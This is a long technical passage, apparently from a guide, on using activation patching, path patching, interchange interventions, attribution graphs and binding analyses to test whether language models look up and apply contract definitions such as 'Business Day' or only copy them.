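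Some researchers corrupt the prompt with random noise instead of using a matched prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared the two methods in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. In one task, the small model GPT-2 completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". The attention heads that copy the name into the answer normally give "Mary" 0.58 of their attention. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", these heads split their attention almost evenly between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. When they replaced that "John" with "Mary", the heads kept their usual pattern but switched names. Restoring a group of heads earlier in the model then brought back the full preference for the right name after the matched replacement, but only about half of it after the noise.

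Zhang and Nanda offer this as tentative evidence that noise disrupts the mechanism under study, and their largest model had only six billion parameters. A simpler objection to using noise in contracts is that a contract with noise in place of "Sunday" has no correct payment date, so the tester can't predict how the answer should change.

The tester should copy activations in both directions, from B into A and from A into B. A third prompt, with an irrelevant sentence of the same length in place of the definition, also helps. Copying an activation from contract A into the third prompt tests whether it is enough to produce "Saturday". Copying from the third prompt into contract A tests whether the model needs the original activation to keep that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda show that these tests can give different results. If two heads both carry the excluded day and either one is enough,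 removing one head's information changes nothing, but supplying it to a run that lacks it restores the answer. If the model needs both heads, removing either one's information changes the answer, but supplying only one's doesn't restore it. An unchanged answer in one direction therefore doesn't prove that a head plays no part.

### The size and direction of the effect

Let D be logit(Saturday) − logit(Sunday), the difference called L in the behavioural test. D_A and D_B are its values in the two ordinary runs, and D_patched is its value in contract A's run after the patch. The effect of the patch is

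effect = (D_A − D_patched) / (D_A − D_B).

An effect of 0 means that the patch didn't change the model's preference, and 1 means that it moved the preference all the way to its value under B. With the invented values D_A = 4, D_B = −4 and D_patched = −2, the effect is (4 + 2)/(4 + 4) = 0.75. The patch moved the preference from 4 in favor of Saturday to 2 in favor of Sunday.

A tester has to report the values of D next to the ratio, because the ratio alone does not show whether the model applied the definition. If the model instead copies the day named in the definition, the signs of D are reversed, so D_A might be −4 and D_B might be 4. Moving B's activation into A's run would then raise D, say to 2, whereas it lowers D in a model that applies the definition. The ratio is (−4 − 2)/(−4 − 4), which is again 0.75.

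Copying can also occur inside a model that gives the right answers. If D_A is 4 and D_B is −4, and patching one head raises D from 4 to 5, that head's effect is −0.125, which means it favours the named day but other parts of the model outweigh it. Switching such heads off would not show that the model can apply the definition. In *From Copying to Composition* (2026), further training reduced the attention of ten copying heads in a small model almost to zero, but the model still preferred the copied ending and never produced the required one.

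An effect of about 0.5 may also mean only that the patch damaged the model. Damage may push the scores for "Saturday" and "Sunday" together, so that D falls from 4 to 0 and the effect is exactly 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the individual scores, and the score for "Monday" should be checked too. In the first example, D changed sign, which can't be explained by the two scores merely becoming equal.

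The ratio is unstable and can be misleading when D_A and D_B are close together. In an example from *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026), a model scored −0.04 on an exam question with the original text and −0.16 with a corrupted version. A small part of the model scored 0.10, which the usual formula converted to 2.15, as if that part had recovered more than twice the effect of the whole model. A contract pair with D_A = 3.0 and D_B = 2.9 would have the same problem. The tester should exclude such pairs from the average ratio but count them, because a model that ignores definitions will produce many of them.

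Logits are a better basis for the measure than probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. If the measure used probabilities, the same contribution from a head would look trivial in one contract and decisive in another.

### Choosing tokens, layers and heads

Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large pieces of the model. The tester first patches the whole residual stream at each combination of token and layer, one at a time. Where the effect is large, the tester patches the attention and MLP outputs separately, and then individual attention heads.

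A full search is expensive. With 32 layers and a prompt of 200 tokens, patching the residual stream alone takes 6,400 runs for each contrast pair. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once from the gradient, which measures how fast D would change with each number in an activation h:

D_patched − D_A ≈ (h_B − h_A) · ∂D/∂h.

Attribution patching needs two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the computation that produces gradients, according to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). It only estimates the effect of each patch, using a straight-line approximation, so a tester should use it to find promising places and then run the actual patches there.

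"Business Day" has at least two tokens, and it isn't obvious which to patch. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split ordinary words into pieces and found that models assemble a word's meaning at its last piece, within roughly the first third of their layers. In Llama 2-7B, patching one early attention output at that piece closed about 51% of the gap between a successful and a failed assembly. The same patch closed only 6% for sequences of two whole words, such as "the cat". "Business" and "Day" are also whole words, so the model may not combine their meanings at "Day" in the same way. The tester should patch each token separately, both together, and also the token that follows them.

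As with probes, reporting only the best of many places would exaggerate the effect. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) uses a better procedure to study how a stated score loss affects a model's decision to ask for help. The researchers scanned eight layers at three places in the prompt, using 128 calibration questions. They then fixed one layer at the number giving the score loss and one at the end of the prompt, and measured the effects on 512 questions from a different test. They patched in both directions and added two controls. Replacing an activation with itself should change nothing, so any change reveals a programming error. Adding a random vector of the same length shows how much any disturbance of that size changes the answer.

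A contract test can follow the same plan, with new defined terms in the final set. The result is an average over the contracts and patches tested, and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) argues that a claim of recovery should state which ones were used.

### Following the definition to the answer

The expected route through the model has three stops. Information about the excluded day starts at the definition's words, moves to "Business Day" in the payment clause, and ends at the last token before the answer. A tester can look for this route in a map of effects by token and layer. The following values are invented for a model with 32 layers, with the definition placed before the clause and a definition that differs in only one token:

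| Patched token | Before layer 1 | After layer 8 | After layer 16 | After layer 24 | After layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded day in the definition | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| "Day" in the payment clause | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Last token before the answer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The results in the outer columns follow from the design of the test. Replacing the excluded day before layer 1 amounts to giving the model contract B, and the vector at the last token after layer 32 completely determines the answer. Both effects must equal 1 in any model whose answers differ between the contracts, so neither is evidence of a mechanism. Only the columns in between can show how information from the definition reaches the last token. The effect at the definition falls once the model has copied its information to later tokens, because changing the definition's activation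 after that doesn't change the copies.

The definition could also affect the answer without passing through the term. The effect would then go straight from the definition to the last token, and the row for "Day" would stay near zero. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) reports a similar case. When Gemma-9B tracked objects in boxes whose contents a sentence swapped, information about the object reached the answer in later layers without going through the tokens that name the box. So a near-zero row at the term, like a negative probe result there, doesn't show that the model ignored the definition.

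If the model does not use the definition at all, D_A and D_B are about equal. The ratios are then meaningless, and the tester should map D_A − D_patched in plain logits. This map will be close to zero everywhere, including the corners where the ratio would otherwise be 1. If the model copies the named day, its map may show the same route as the table, but D will move in the opposite direction.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) maps which tokens affect the rhymes that Qwen3 models write. The researchers changed the last word of a first line, for example from "night" to "dark", and patched activations either at that word or at the line break after it. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the effect at the word peaked at 0.74, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 0.93. At the line break, the effect was indistinguishable from zero at every model size tested. The intervals are wide because the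 study used only five pairs of lines, so a small effect at the line break remains possible. A map for contracts should also show confidence intervals, calculated over terms rather than individual questions.

The closest published test of the route from definition to answer for redefined words is *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026). Each item gives a familiar word a new meaning and offers a rival answer that suits the old one. For instance, "doctor" may be redefined as "forest", with "hospital" as the rival. The model's preference for "forest" is weaker when the defined word is "doctor" than when it is a word with little meaning of its own. The researchers patched activations in five models with one to two billion parameters to see what would remove this interference. Patching three positions together (the defined word, the target word in the definition and the later use of the defined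 word) restored nearly all of the lost preference. In every model, patching all three worked better on average on new items than patching the best pair. When the researchers took the activation at the target word from an unrelated item, recovery fell for every item they tested.

This is good evidence that the definition and the later use both matter, but it doesn't distinguish applying a definition from copying it, because the definition itself supplies the correct answer. It also concerns a different contrast from the Business Day pair. The ordinary meaning of "Business Day" is the same in contracts A and B, so patching between them can't reveal where that meaning interferes. A tester looking for this interference should patch between "Business Day" and the invented word "Velk" under the same definition.

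### Path patching

Ordinary patching changes everything that depends on the patched activation. Suppose that one head reads the definition, another contributes to the answer at the last token, and patching the first head changes D. The first head could affect the answer through the second head or in some other way. Path patching tests the connection between them by changing only what the first head passes to the second.

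In the procedure from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the tester first runs the model normally on both contracts. In another run on contract A, the tester replaces the reading head's output with its output from B, holds every other head's output at its value from A, and records what the answering head would then produce. In a final run on contract A, the tester replaces the answering head's output with this recorded one, lets everything after it run normally, and measures D. Any change in D must have passed from the reading head to the answering head without going through a third head.

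Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to test a whole explanation at once. The researcher lists the paths that supposedly matter, gives those paths the original input, and gives every other path the altered input. If the explanation is right, the output should not change. They measure success as

proportion explained = 1 − (average unexplained change) / (average total change).

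In the contract, the explanation might be that only paths through "Business Day" matter. The tester would feed contract A along these paths and contract B along all others. If D is 4 under A, −4 under B and 2 in this mixed run, D has fallen by 2 of the 8 points between A and B. That 2 is the unexplained change, so the paths explain 75% of the effect.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried this on the textbook account of induction heads, in a small model with two layers of attention and no MLPs. In that account, an early head marks each token with the one before it, and a later head uses that mark to find what followed the current token last time and repeats it. These paths explained 28.2% of the effect. Also letting the later heads receive the relevant tokens through other early heads raised this to 48.6%. The textbook account describes a real mechanism, but over half of the effect on individual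 predictions remained unexplained. An equally tidy account of how a model uses a contract definition needs the same test, because a large effect at each of the three stops doesn't establish that the connections between them carry most of it.

### Swapping only the excluded day

Even a patch at a single token can change too much. By the last token, the activation may hold the excluded day, the day of the notice and the finished answer. The tester needs to replace only the excluded day.

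In one contract, the definition excludes Monday, the notice arrives on Tuesday, and payment is due on Wednesday. In another, the definition excludes Wednesday, the notice arrives on Saturday, and payment is due on Sunday. If the tester patches only the excluded day from the second contract into the first, the notice still arrives on Tuesday but Wednesday no longer counts, so the answer should be "Thursday", which appears in neither contract and is not the correct answer to either. If the patch transfers the finished answer instead, the output will be "Sunday". If the patch does nothing, merely erases the exclusion, or makes the model copy the excluded day, the output will be "Wednesday".

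This is an interchange intervention. Researchers write a simple causal model of the task, here with one variable for the excluded day and one for the notice day. They swap the value of one variable in the causal model to predict an answer, then swap the corresponding activations in the language model to see whether it gives that answer. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer. Many researchers use "interchange intervention" and "activation patching" as synonyms, but an interchange intervention tests a prediction from an explicit causal model of the task.

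A variable need not correspond to particular numbers in the activation. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that takes two inputs and should answer "true" only when both are 1. It has two units, which mix the inputs x₁ and x₂ by a rotation of 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

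The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero, and this is right for every input. Copying h₁ from the run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) leaves the answer "false", because the total is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26. The answer should have become "true", since the copy was meant to supply the missing 1. The test failed because the experimenter copied the wrong value. If the experimenter first rotates the two units back by 20 degrees, each new coordinate equals one input, and copying the first coordinate changes the answer to "true".

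Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation in a larger network. It multiplies the activation h by a rotation matrix R to get z = Rh, replaces the first k coordinates of z with those from the other run, and rotates the result back. Gradient descent adjusts R so that the answers match the causal model's predictions as often as possible. These k coordinates form a subspace, a set of directions in the activation that the tester can change together. The original method requires the tester to try different values of k, while the version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns k along with R.

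Geiger and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on two tasks. The first task was to judge whether the items matched in both of two pairs or in neither. The network had separate variables for "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal", and the researchers could not break these down into representations of the individual items. The second task was to judge whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". There, a subspace behaved exactly like a variable for entailment but contained representations of the two words, not of the relation between them.

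The subspace for a contract might similarly contain only the word "Wednesday", with a later step treating it as the excluded day. The model would still be applying the definition, since it could not reach "Thursday" without a step that excludes Wednesday. But the tester could not claim that this subspace alone represents "Wednesday does not count".

The tester should train the search on some terms and combinations of days and report its accuracy on others, as with a probe. In the Business Day test, a useful subspace would transfer the excluded day to new terms and new notice dates without transferring the answer.

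### Attribution graphs

To use patching, a researcher must first guess where to look and what to compare. An attribution graph starts from a single prompt and shows which internal features contributed to the answer and which other features they acted through. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses these graphs to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

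The researchers first trained a separate network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs using 30 million features, of which only a few are active at a time. For a given prompt, they replaced the MLPs with these features and added error terms to correct any differences. They also fixed the attention patterns and the scaling steps between layers at their values from the original run. This makes the effect of one feature on another linear, so a single number can describe each connection in the graph. They then removed weak connections and grouped related features by hand.

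One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model could have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas promoted features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also had a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

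The researchers then tested the graph on the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital stayed largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Replacing "Texas", an intermediate result that the prompt never mentioned, changed the answer to the one that follows from California, which is the same kind of evidence that a contract test needs.

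Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from these successes. Even in these cases, they say, the graph captures a small fraction of what the model does. Because the graph describes an imitation of the model, anything inferred from it about the original model is a hypothesis until an intervention confirms it.

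Fixing the attention patterns is a more serious limit for contracts than for the Dallas example. The graph can show that information about Sunday reached the payment clause and influenced the answer. It can't show why a head at "Business Day" attended to the right definition instead of the definition of "Settlement Day", the step that connects the term to its meaning. Results also may not carry over between models. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers found features for a planned rhyme at the line break, but patching at the same position found nothing in the Qwen3 models.

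Later work has made circuit tracing somewhat more complete and reduced the manual work it takes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) presents a transcoder whose layers share one limit on the number of active features. On 100 prompts, it scored slightly higher than a version with a fixed limit for each layer on two measures of how much of the computation the features capture (0.617 against 0.577, and 0.902 against 0.894). *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group features automatically, which reduces the manual work but does not change the underlying graph.

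In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the model's own MLP neurons instead of using a transcoder, and estimated each neuron's contribution with a single backward pass. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons almost completely accounted for whether the model chose a singular or plural verb. They also repeated the Dallas analysis on the instruction-tuned version of that model, found small groups of neurons that link a city to its state, and changed the answer by adjusting them. Anyone can run this method on an open-weight model without training a second network, so it is probably the more practical choice for a contract test. But it too holds the attention patterns fixed while estimating contributions.

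Wu and Barez's method searches for a circuit, a small set of connections between attention heads and MLPs that reproduces the model's answer to one prompt. On multiple-choice exam questions, 1.3% of the connections recovered about 60% of the model's performance on average, by a revised measure bounded between 0 and 1. On a contract, a circuit could show that the answer depends on a connection from a head that attends to the definition. The circuit wouldn't show what information that connection carries, so the tester would still have to patch in the corresponding signal from contract B and check that the payment date moves from Saturday to Sunday.

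## Recognising a look-up of the definition

A contract that defines both "Business Day" and "Settlement Day" requires a model to keep the two definitions apart. Researchers use the term "binding" for the internal link between a name and the content a prompt assigns to it. They have studied binding mostly in short, artificial texts, and their results suggest what a look-up of a definition should look like inside a model and how it should respond to patching.

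### Labels that pair a term with its content

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short passages saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. They propose that the model gives each pair an internal label, called a binding ID. The activations at "Alice" and "France" share one label, and those at "Bob" and "Thailand" share another. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country with the same label as Bob.

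In Meta's LLaMA-30b, this label behaves like a vector added to the activation:

activation at a country = f(country) + b(k),

where k is the pair's place in the passage. Feng and Steinhardt could not observe b(k) directly, so they averaged activations over 500 samples and took the difference between the first and second places. Adding this difference to one country's activation and subtracting it from the other's should exchange the labels, so that Alice goes with Thailand. After the exchange, the share of answers that fitted the original text fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Exchanging the labels of the two people had the same effect. Exchanging both sets of labels restored the original pairs, and at least 97% of answers were right again. Random vectors of the same length changed almost nothing.

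A tester can try this with a Friday notice and a contract in which "Business Day" excludes Sunday and "Settlement Day" excludes Saturday. Swapping the labels of the two terms should change the answer from Saturday to Sunday, and also swapping the labels of the two excluded days should change it back. If the tester computes the added vector by averaging over contracts with many different excluded days, the vector won't favour any particular day, so adding it can't simply insert a finished answer.

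Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model, and the exchanges worked better in larger models. The labels also transfer between tasks. In passages with three pairs, labels estimated from sentences about people's favourite foods gave 80% accuracy on the capitals task, close to the 88% from labels estimated on the capitals task itself. Random vectors gave 31%, about chance.

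Two of their results are less encouraging for contracts. When a short biography was used instead of the country, replacing the activation at the person's name still worked, but replacing the one at the biography's first token did not, because the information was spread over many tokens. A definition is also a phrase, so a tester should start with the labels on the terms. In a multiple-choice task, another model, Tulu-13b, didn't use binding IDs. It stored each option's letter and text together at the end of that option's text, and copying two tokens from there was nearly enough to change which letter went with which option. Failing to find binding IDs therefore doesn't show that the model hasn't connected a term with its definition.

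### Pointers and addresses

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe how a model fetches content once it knows which item it needs. In their stories, one person fills a bottle with beer and another fills a cup with coffee, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. The model copies a reference to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside the content the model may need later, called the payload. The other, the pointer, sits at the token where the model needs that content. An attention head matches the pointer to the address and brings the payload forward. They call this a lookback, and it differs from an induction head in that the model copies the reference to both ends of the link.

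In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the references record order, such as "first drink" or "second drink". Prakash and colleagues gave the model a story whose right answer was "coffee", the drink mentioned second. A new story reversed the order of the people and containers and used different drinks, and its right answer was "tea", mentioned first. They then copied the activation at the last token from the new story into the original. At any layer from 34 to 52, this made the model answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is the first drink in the original. The activation must therefore have held a reference to the first drink and not yet the word "tea". Copying the activation after layer 56 produced "tea", so the model retrieves the word somewhere between layers 52 and 56.

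Another of their experiments shows how a tester could miss a look-up. They added sentences stating whether each person could see the other's actions, then patched in activations from a story where this was different. Patching the added sentence changed the model's answer at layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. In between, only patching both places together changed it. Their explanation is that in these layers the sentence holds the address and the question holds the pointer, so changing only one of them breaks the match. A gap in the middle layers of a contract test's map could have the same cause. Before concluding that the model has lost the definition, the tester should patch the definition and the payment clause together.

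Each of these experiments used 80 samples that the model had already answered correctly. Smaller models often failed at the task, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got only 31% right when the story included the sentences about who could see whom. The stories contain just two people and two containers, so "the second", "the last" and "the other one" all refer to the same item. Longer lists are needed to find out what the reference records.

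### Place, term and pointer

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tests models on lists of up to 20 entries, such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", and distinguishes three ways for a model to retrieve an entry. A positional mechanism uses the entry's place in the list, a lexical mechanism uses the word in the question, and a reflexive mechanism uses a direct pointer to the answer's token.

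All three lead to the same answer on an ordinary prompt, so the researchers built pairs of prompts that distinguish them. In a contract version, the first contract could define four terms in this order: "Settlement Day" excludes Monday, "Delivery Day" Tuesday, "Review Day" Wednesday and "Business Day" Thursday. The question asked is which day is not a Business Day, and the answer is Thursday. The second contract defines "Delivery Day" first, excluding Monday, and "Settlement Day" second, excluding Wednesday. Its "Review Day" excludes Tuesday, and the question is about Settlement Day. The tester copies the last token's activation from the second contract into the first, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer.

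| What the copied activation contains | Answer in the original contract |
|---|---|
| The entry's place (second) | Tuesday |
| The term (Settlement Day) | Monday |
| A pointer to the content (Wednesday) | Wednesday |
| Nothing relevant | Thursday |

The model could also have answered "Wednesday" because the patch copied a finished answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguished these cases with a second prompt whose answer did not occur in the original. The model did not give that answer when they patched the last layer before retrieval, but it did when they patched one layer later. The earlier activation therefore held a pointer whose target was missing from the original prompt.

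With 20 entries, the positional mechanism almost alone determined the answer at the start and end of the list. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many others came from entries near the indicated place. The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarise it in a formula for the score of entry i:

Yᵢ = w_P · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_L · [i = i_L] + w_R · [i = i_R].

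i_P, i_L and i_R are the entries indicated by place, term and pointer, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve around i_P that is widest for places in the middle, and the weights w_L and w_R also depend on the entry.

The formula's predictions scored 0.95 on average against the answers of Gemma 2 2B, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that always chose the entry at i_P scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all entries alike. This understates how useful place is, because the simpler formula allows no uncertainty about it. The bell curve alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84.

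In a definition, the content usually follows the term. For answers in that position, removing the lexical part lowered the match from 0.94 to 0.75, while removing the pointer lowered it only to 0.92. Looking up a definition should therefore depend mostly on the term and its place. Using the place still counts as a look-up, since the model has to use the term in the question to work out which entry it needs. But the model can pick a neighbouring entry this way, so a tester should check whether wrong answers about terms in the middle of a list match the definitions next to them. Such errors may be much rarer in ordinary use than after patching, because Gemma 2 2B consistently gave the right answer when place and the other main signal indicated the same answer.

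These results may seem to conflict with those of Feng and Steinhardt, who changed the apparent positions of activations and found that the pairs stayed almost entirely intact. Both findings can be true if the model records an entry's place in the list when it first reads it, because the activation would then keep that record even if an experimenter later moved it.

### A model that learned to follow chains

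Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small model from scratch and followed how a look-up developed. The model had 38 million parameters and 12 layers, and was trained on 450,000 programs. Each program had 16 lines that set a letter equal to a digit or to another letter, and a last line naming the letter whose value the model had to give. For example, if k = 2, j = k and w = j, finding that w is 2 takes three steps. Equal numbers of programs required one, two, three and four steps. The programs also contained distractors, such as b = j, which branches off the chain without affecting w.

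Training went through three phases. For the first 800 steps, the model learned only that the answer was a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56%, as the model learned to answer with the digit on the first line unless the second line contained one, in which case it gave that digit instead. When the answer was on the first line, the model was right over 90% of the time. This shortcut worked because long chains tend to begin near the top of a program. In the last phase, accuracy rose above 99% for chains of every length and answers on any line.

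To test whether the model had replaced its shortcuts with a general procedure, Wu and colleagues changed the digit at the start of the chain and patched the resulting activations into the original run. In most programs, the information about the digit moved step by step along the chain. Some of the attention heads that carried it changed from step to step, but head 3 in layer 8 took part in both the second and third steps. In programs of two or more steps with the answer on the first line, however, the information went straight to the last token in the earliest layers, without passing through the intermediate letters. The model used this shortcut until the end of training, while the second-line shortcut mattered only early on. A tester who saw only the final score would probably miss this and conclude that the general procedure had replaced the shortcuts.

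Wu and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism builds on the first-line shortcut and overrides it when necessary. Their results clearly show that both routes exist, but the overriding is more of an interpretation. They used patches to trace only the digit that determined the answer, so when that digit was on a later line, they could not tell whether the model also sent the first line's digit to the last token and then overrode it.

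The trace was also incomplete for the longest chains, which had four steps. Patching had no visible effect beyond the second line, even though the model answered these programs almost perfectly. The model may have spread the information over several tokens or used a route that the experiment did not cover, so an incomplete trace does not rule out a correct procedure.

In the general mechanism, the digits and the letters' names occupied separate sets of directions in the activations. Swapping only the digit directions produced the predicted answer 92% of the time, and swapping only the name directions did so 87% of the time. This is a useful precedent for contracts, where a tester needs to change the name of the term a definition refers to separately from that term's content.

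### Nested definitions as a test

A nested definition gives a contract the same kind of chain. Suppose a contract contains these provisions, and the notice arrives on Friday:

- "Business Day" means any day except Sunday.
- "Settlement Day" means any day except Saturday and Sunday.
- "Payment Date" means the first Business Day after the notice.
- Payment is due on the Payment Date.

Payment is due on Saturday. To work this out from the definitions, the model has to get from "Payment Date" to "Business Day", find which day that term excludes, and count from Friday. The crudest positional shortcut would be to use whichever definition comes first, much as the small model used the first line of the program. This gives the right answer here, so the tester has to change one part of the contract at a time:

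| Change to the contract | Following both definitions | Using the first definition |
|---|---|---|
| None | Saturday | Saturday |
| "Business Day" excludes Saturday instead of Sunday | Sunday | Sunday |
| "Payment Date" is the first Settlement Day | Monday | Saturday |
| "Payment Date" is the third Business Day | Tuesday | Tuesday |
| "Settlement Day" comes first in the list | Saturday | Monday |

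Changing which term "Payment Date" refers to exposes the shortcut, as does changing the order of the list. Changing the excluded day is the most obvious test, but it does not expose the shortcut.

The tester can then patch activations from the altered contracts into the original. If the altered contract changes the excluded day, patching the definition of "Business Day" in early layers should change the answer to Sunday. In later layers, patching the words "Business Day" inside the definition of "Payment Date" may have the same effect, and in still later layers, so may patching "Payment Date" in the payment clause. If the definition affects the answer only through a direct route to the last token, the model may be using the shortcut. But a look-up can also go directly to the last token, as in the study of objects in boxes, so the tester should also patch the reference from "Business Day"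 to "Settlement Day". If the answer then changes to Monday, the model is using the reference. If the answer stays at Saturday at every layer, even when the tester patches the later tokens that could hold a copy of the reference, the model is more likely to be using the shortcut.

The method Prakash and colleagues used can also show when the model turns the reference into content. The tester prepares a second contract in which "Payment Date" also refers to "Settlement Day", but "Settlement Day" excludes only Saturday. The tester then copies the activation at "Settlement Day" in the second contract's "Payment Date" definition into the original contract, replacing the activation at "Business Day". If the copied activation contains only a reference, the model will look up "Settlement Day" in the original contract and answer "Monday". If it already contains the content, the model will answer "Sunday".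 The answer may change from one layer to the next, as it did from "beer" to "tea".

The order of the definitions affects which tokens the tester should examine. In Wu and colleagues' programs, every letter had a value before another line used it. But contracts often list definitions alphabetically, so "Affiliate" comes before "Control", the term it depends on, and the model can combine the two only at a later token. A tester should run the nested contract in both orders and expect the effects to appear at different tokens.

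Feng and Steinhardt provide some evidence that a general-purpose model can take an extra step after a look-up. They told LLaMA-65b which country's capital each person lived in and then which colour the resident of each city liked. To name a person's favourite colour, the model had to go from the person to the country, then to the capital, then to the colour. It was right 73% to 79% of the time. Exchanging the people's labels reduced accuracy to about 25%, and exchanging the countries' labels as well brought it back to 71% to 77%. So the model used the pairing in the later steps too. But it had learned the link between a country and its capital in training, whereas in the nested contract both links come from the prompt.

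### Symbols with no fixed meaning

In ordinary contracts, knowledge from training can always supply part of an answer. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) removed this possibility by training a small model on symbols whose meanings changed with every prompt. Each symbol stood for an element of a finite group, which is a set with an operation that follows certain rules, such as the hours on a clock with addition. The prompt listed facts such as "kc = f", and the model had to complete a new one. It reached nearly perfect accuracy, even on groups absent from its training.

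Much of this accuracy could have come from copying. With 200 facts in the prompt, about 90% of questions had an answer that the model could copy from an earlier fact. Todd and colleagues therefore wrote sets of questions that each required a particular method. With 50 facts in the prompt, the model's accuracy was:

| Method required | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Copying the same fact | 100.0% |
| Copying the fact with its two symbols reversed | 98.0% |
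| Recognising the element that leaves others unchanged | 99.0% |
| Eliminating answers that other facts rule out | 97.0% |
| Chaining several facts together | 60.2% |

The last method is the closest to a nested definition. For instance, if ab = c, bd = e and cd = f, then ae = f, because both products equal abd. The model of Wu and colleagues learned to follow chains almost perfectly, so the low score doesn't show that such models can't chain facts. The training may explain the difference. Three-quarters of the programs required more than one step. In the algebra task, the other methods solved most questions, and chaining increased the share covered by only 3.6 percentage points.

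Todd and colleagues also found that a single attention head in a four-layer model was responsible for copying. Patching that head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.91 on average, while patching any other head raised it by no more than 0.08. When the prompt contained "ck = f" but not the answer to "kc", the same head copied "f", which can be wrong because the order of the symbols matters in some groups. More than 97% of the time, the head promoted the symbol it attended to, whether or not that symbol was the right answer. When the researchers added a false fact, "kc = j", to a prompt that already contained "kc = f", the head promoted both "j" and "f".

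In the Business Day contract, a head like this would promote "Sunday" even though the definition excludes it. Finding a head that attends to the right definition is therefore evidence that the model retrieves the definition, but not that it applies it.

### From short lists to long contracts

Of these studies, only the one by Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how retrieval changes over long distances. They put filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the entries of a list, increasing its length to about 10,000 tokens, or perhaps fifteen to twenty pages of a contract. The three mechanisms worked much as before even with ten times as many tokens. With still more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise. At 10,000 tokens, almost no information about position remained for the first half of the list, except for the first entry. They suggest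 that this may help explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

The experiment used one small model, Gemma 2 2B, so the distance at which its retrieval weakened is a poor guide to larger models. The filler separated the entries, whereas a contract usually keeps its definitions together and puts the long stretch of text between them and the clause. The filler was also chosen to contain nothing the model needed to track, but in a real contract the pages in between are full of other defined terms and repeated uses of "Business Day". Any of those uses could hold a copy of the definition that the tester would also have to patch.

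The AstraZeneca agreement also has 52 definitions, more than twice as many as the longest list in these experiments, and some run to several lines. Feng and Steinhardt had difficulty with biographies, which suggests that replacing one token won't be enough for such definitions.

The general idea of a look-up, in which the model matches a reference at the clause to one stored with the definition, is most likely to carry over, because it appeared in different tasks and several families of models. Layer numbers, individual heads and the balance between place and term are less likely to carry over. A tester should therefore find the look-up in the short contract first, then lengthen the contract in stages and repeat the patches at each stage. The number of definitions and the distance to the clause are best increased separately, since otherwise either could explain a failure. Ordinary contract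 text should replace the filler only after that, because it adds competing terms and further uses of the term under test.

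## Separating use of the definition from imitation of examples

People often put solved cases in a prompt to show a model what kind of answer they want. In a contract test, these in-context examples give the model a second way to reach an answer. Suppose a prompt contains Definition B, under which Saturday does not count, and two solved cases. Notice on Monday makes payment due on Tuesday, and notice on Tuesday makes it due on Wednesday. Both answers are correct under Definition B, but they also fit Definition A, the ordinary meaning, and a rule that payment is always due the day after notice. If notice arrives on Friday, payment is due on Sunday under Definition B but on Saturday under the next-day rule.

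These examples do not contradict the definition, because neither involves a weekend. An example in which a Friday notice led to payment on Saturday would contradict it. Such an example makes the right answer less certain, as does a clause that uses a defined term in its ordinary sense, and each needs a separate condition.

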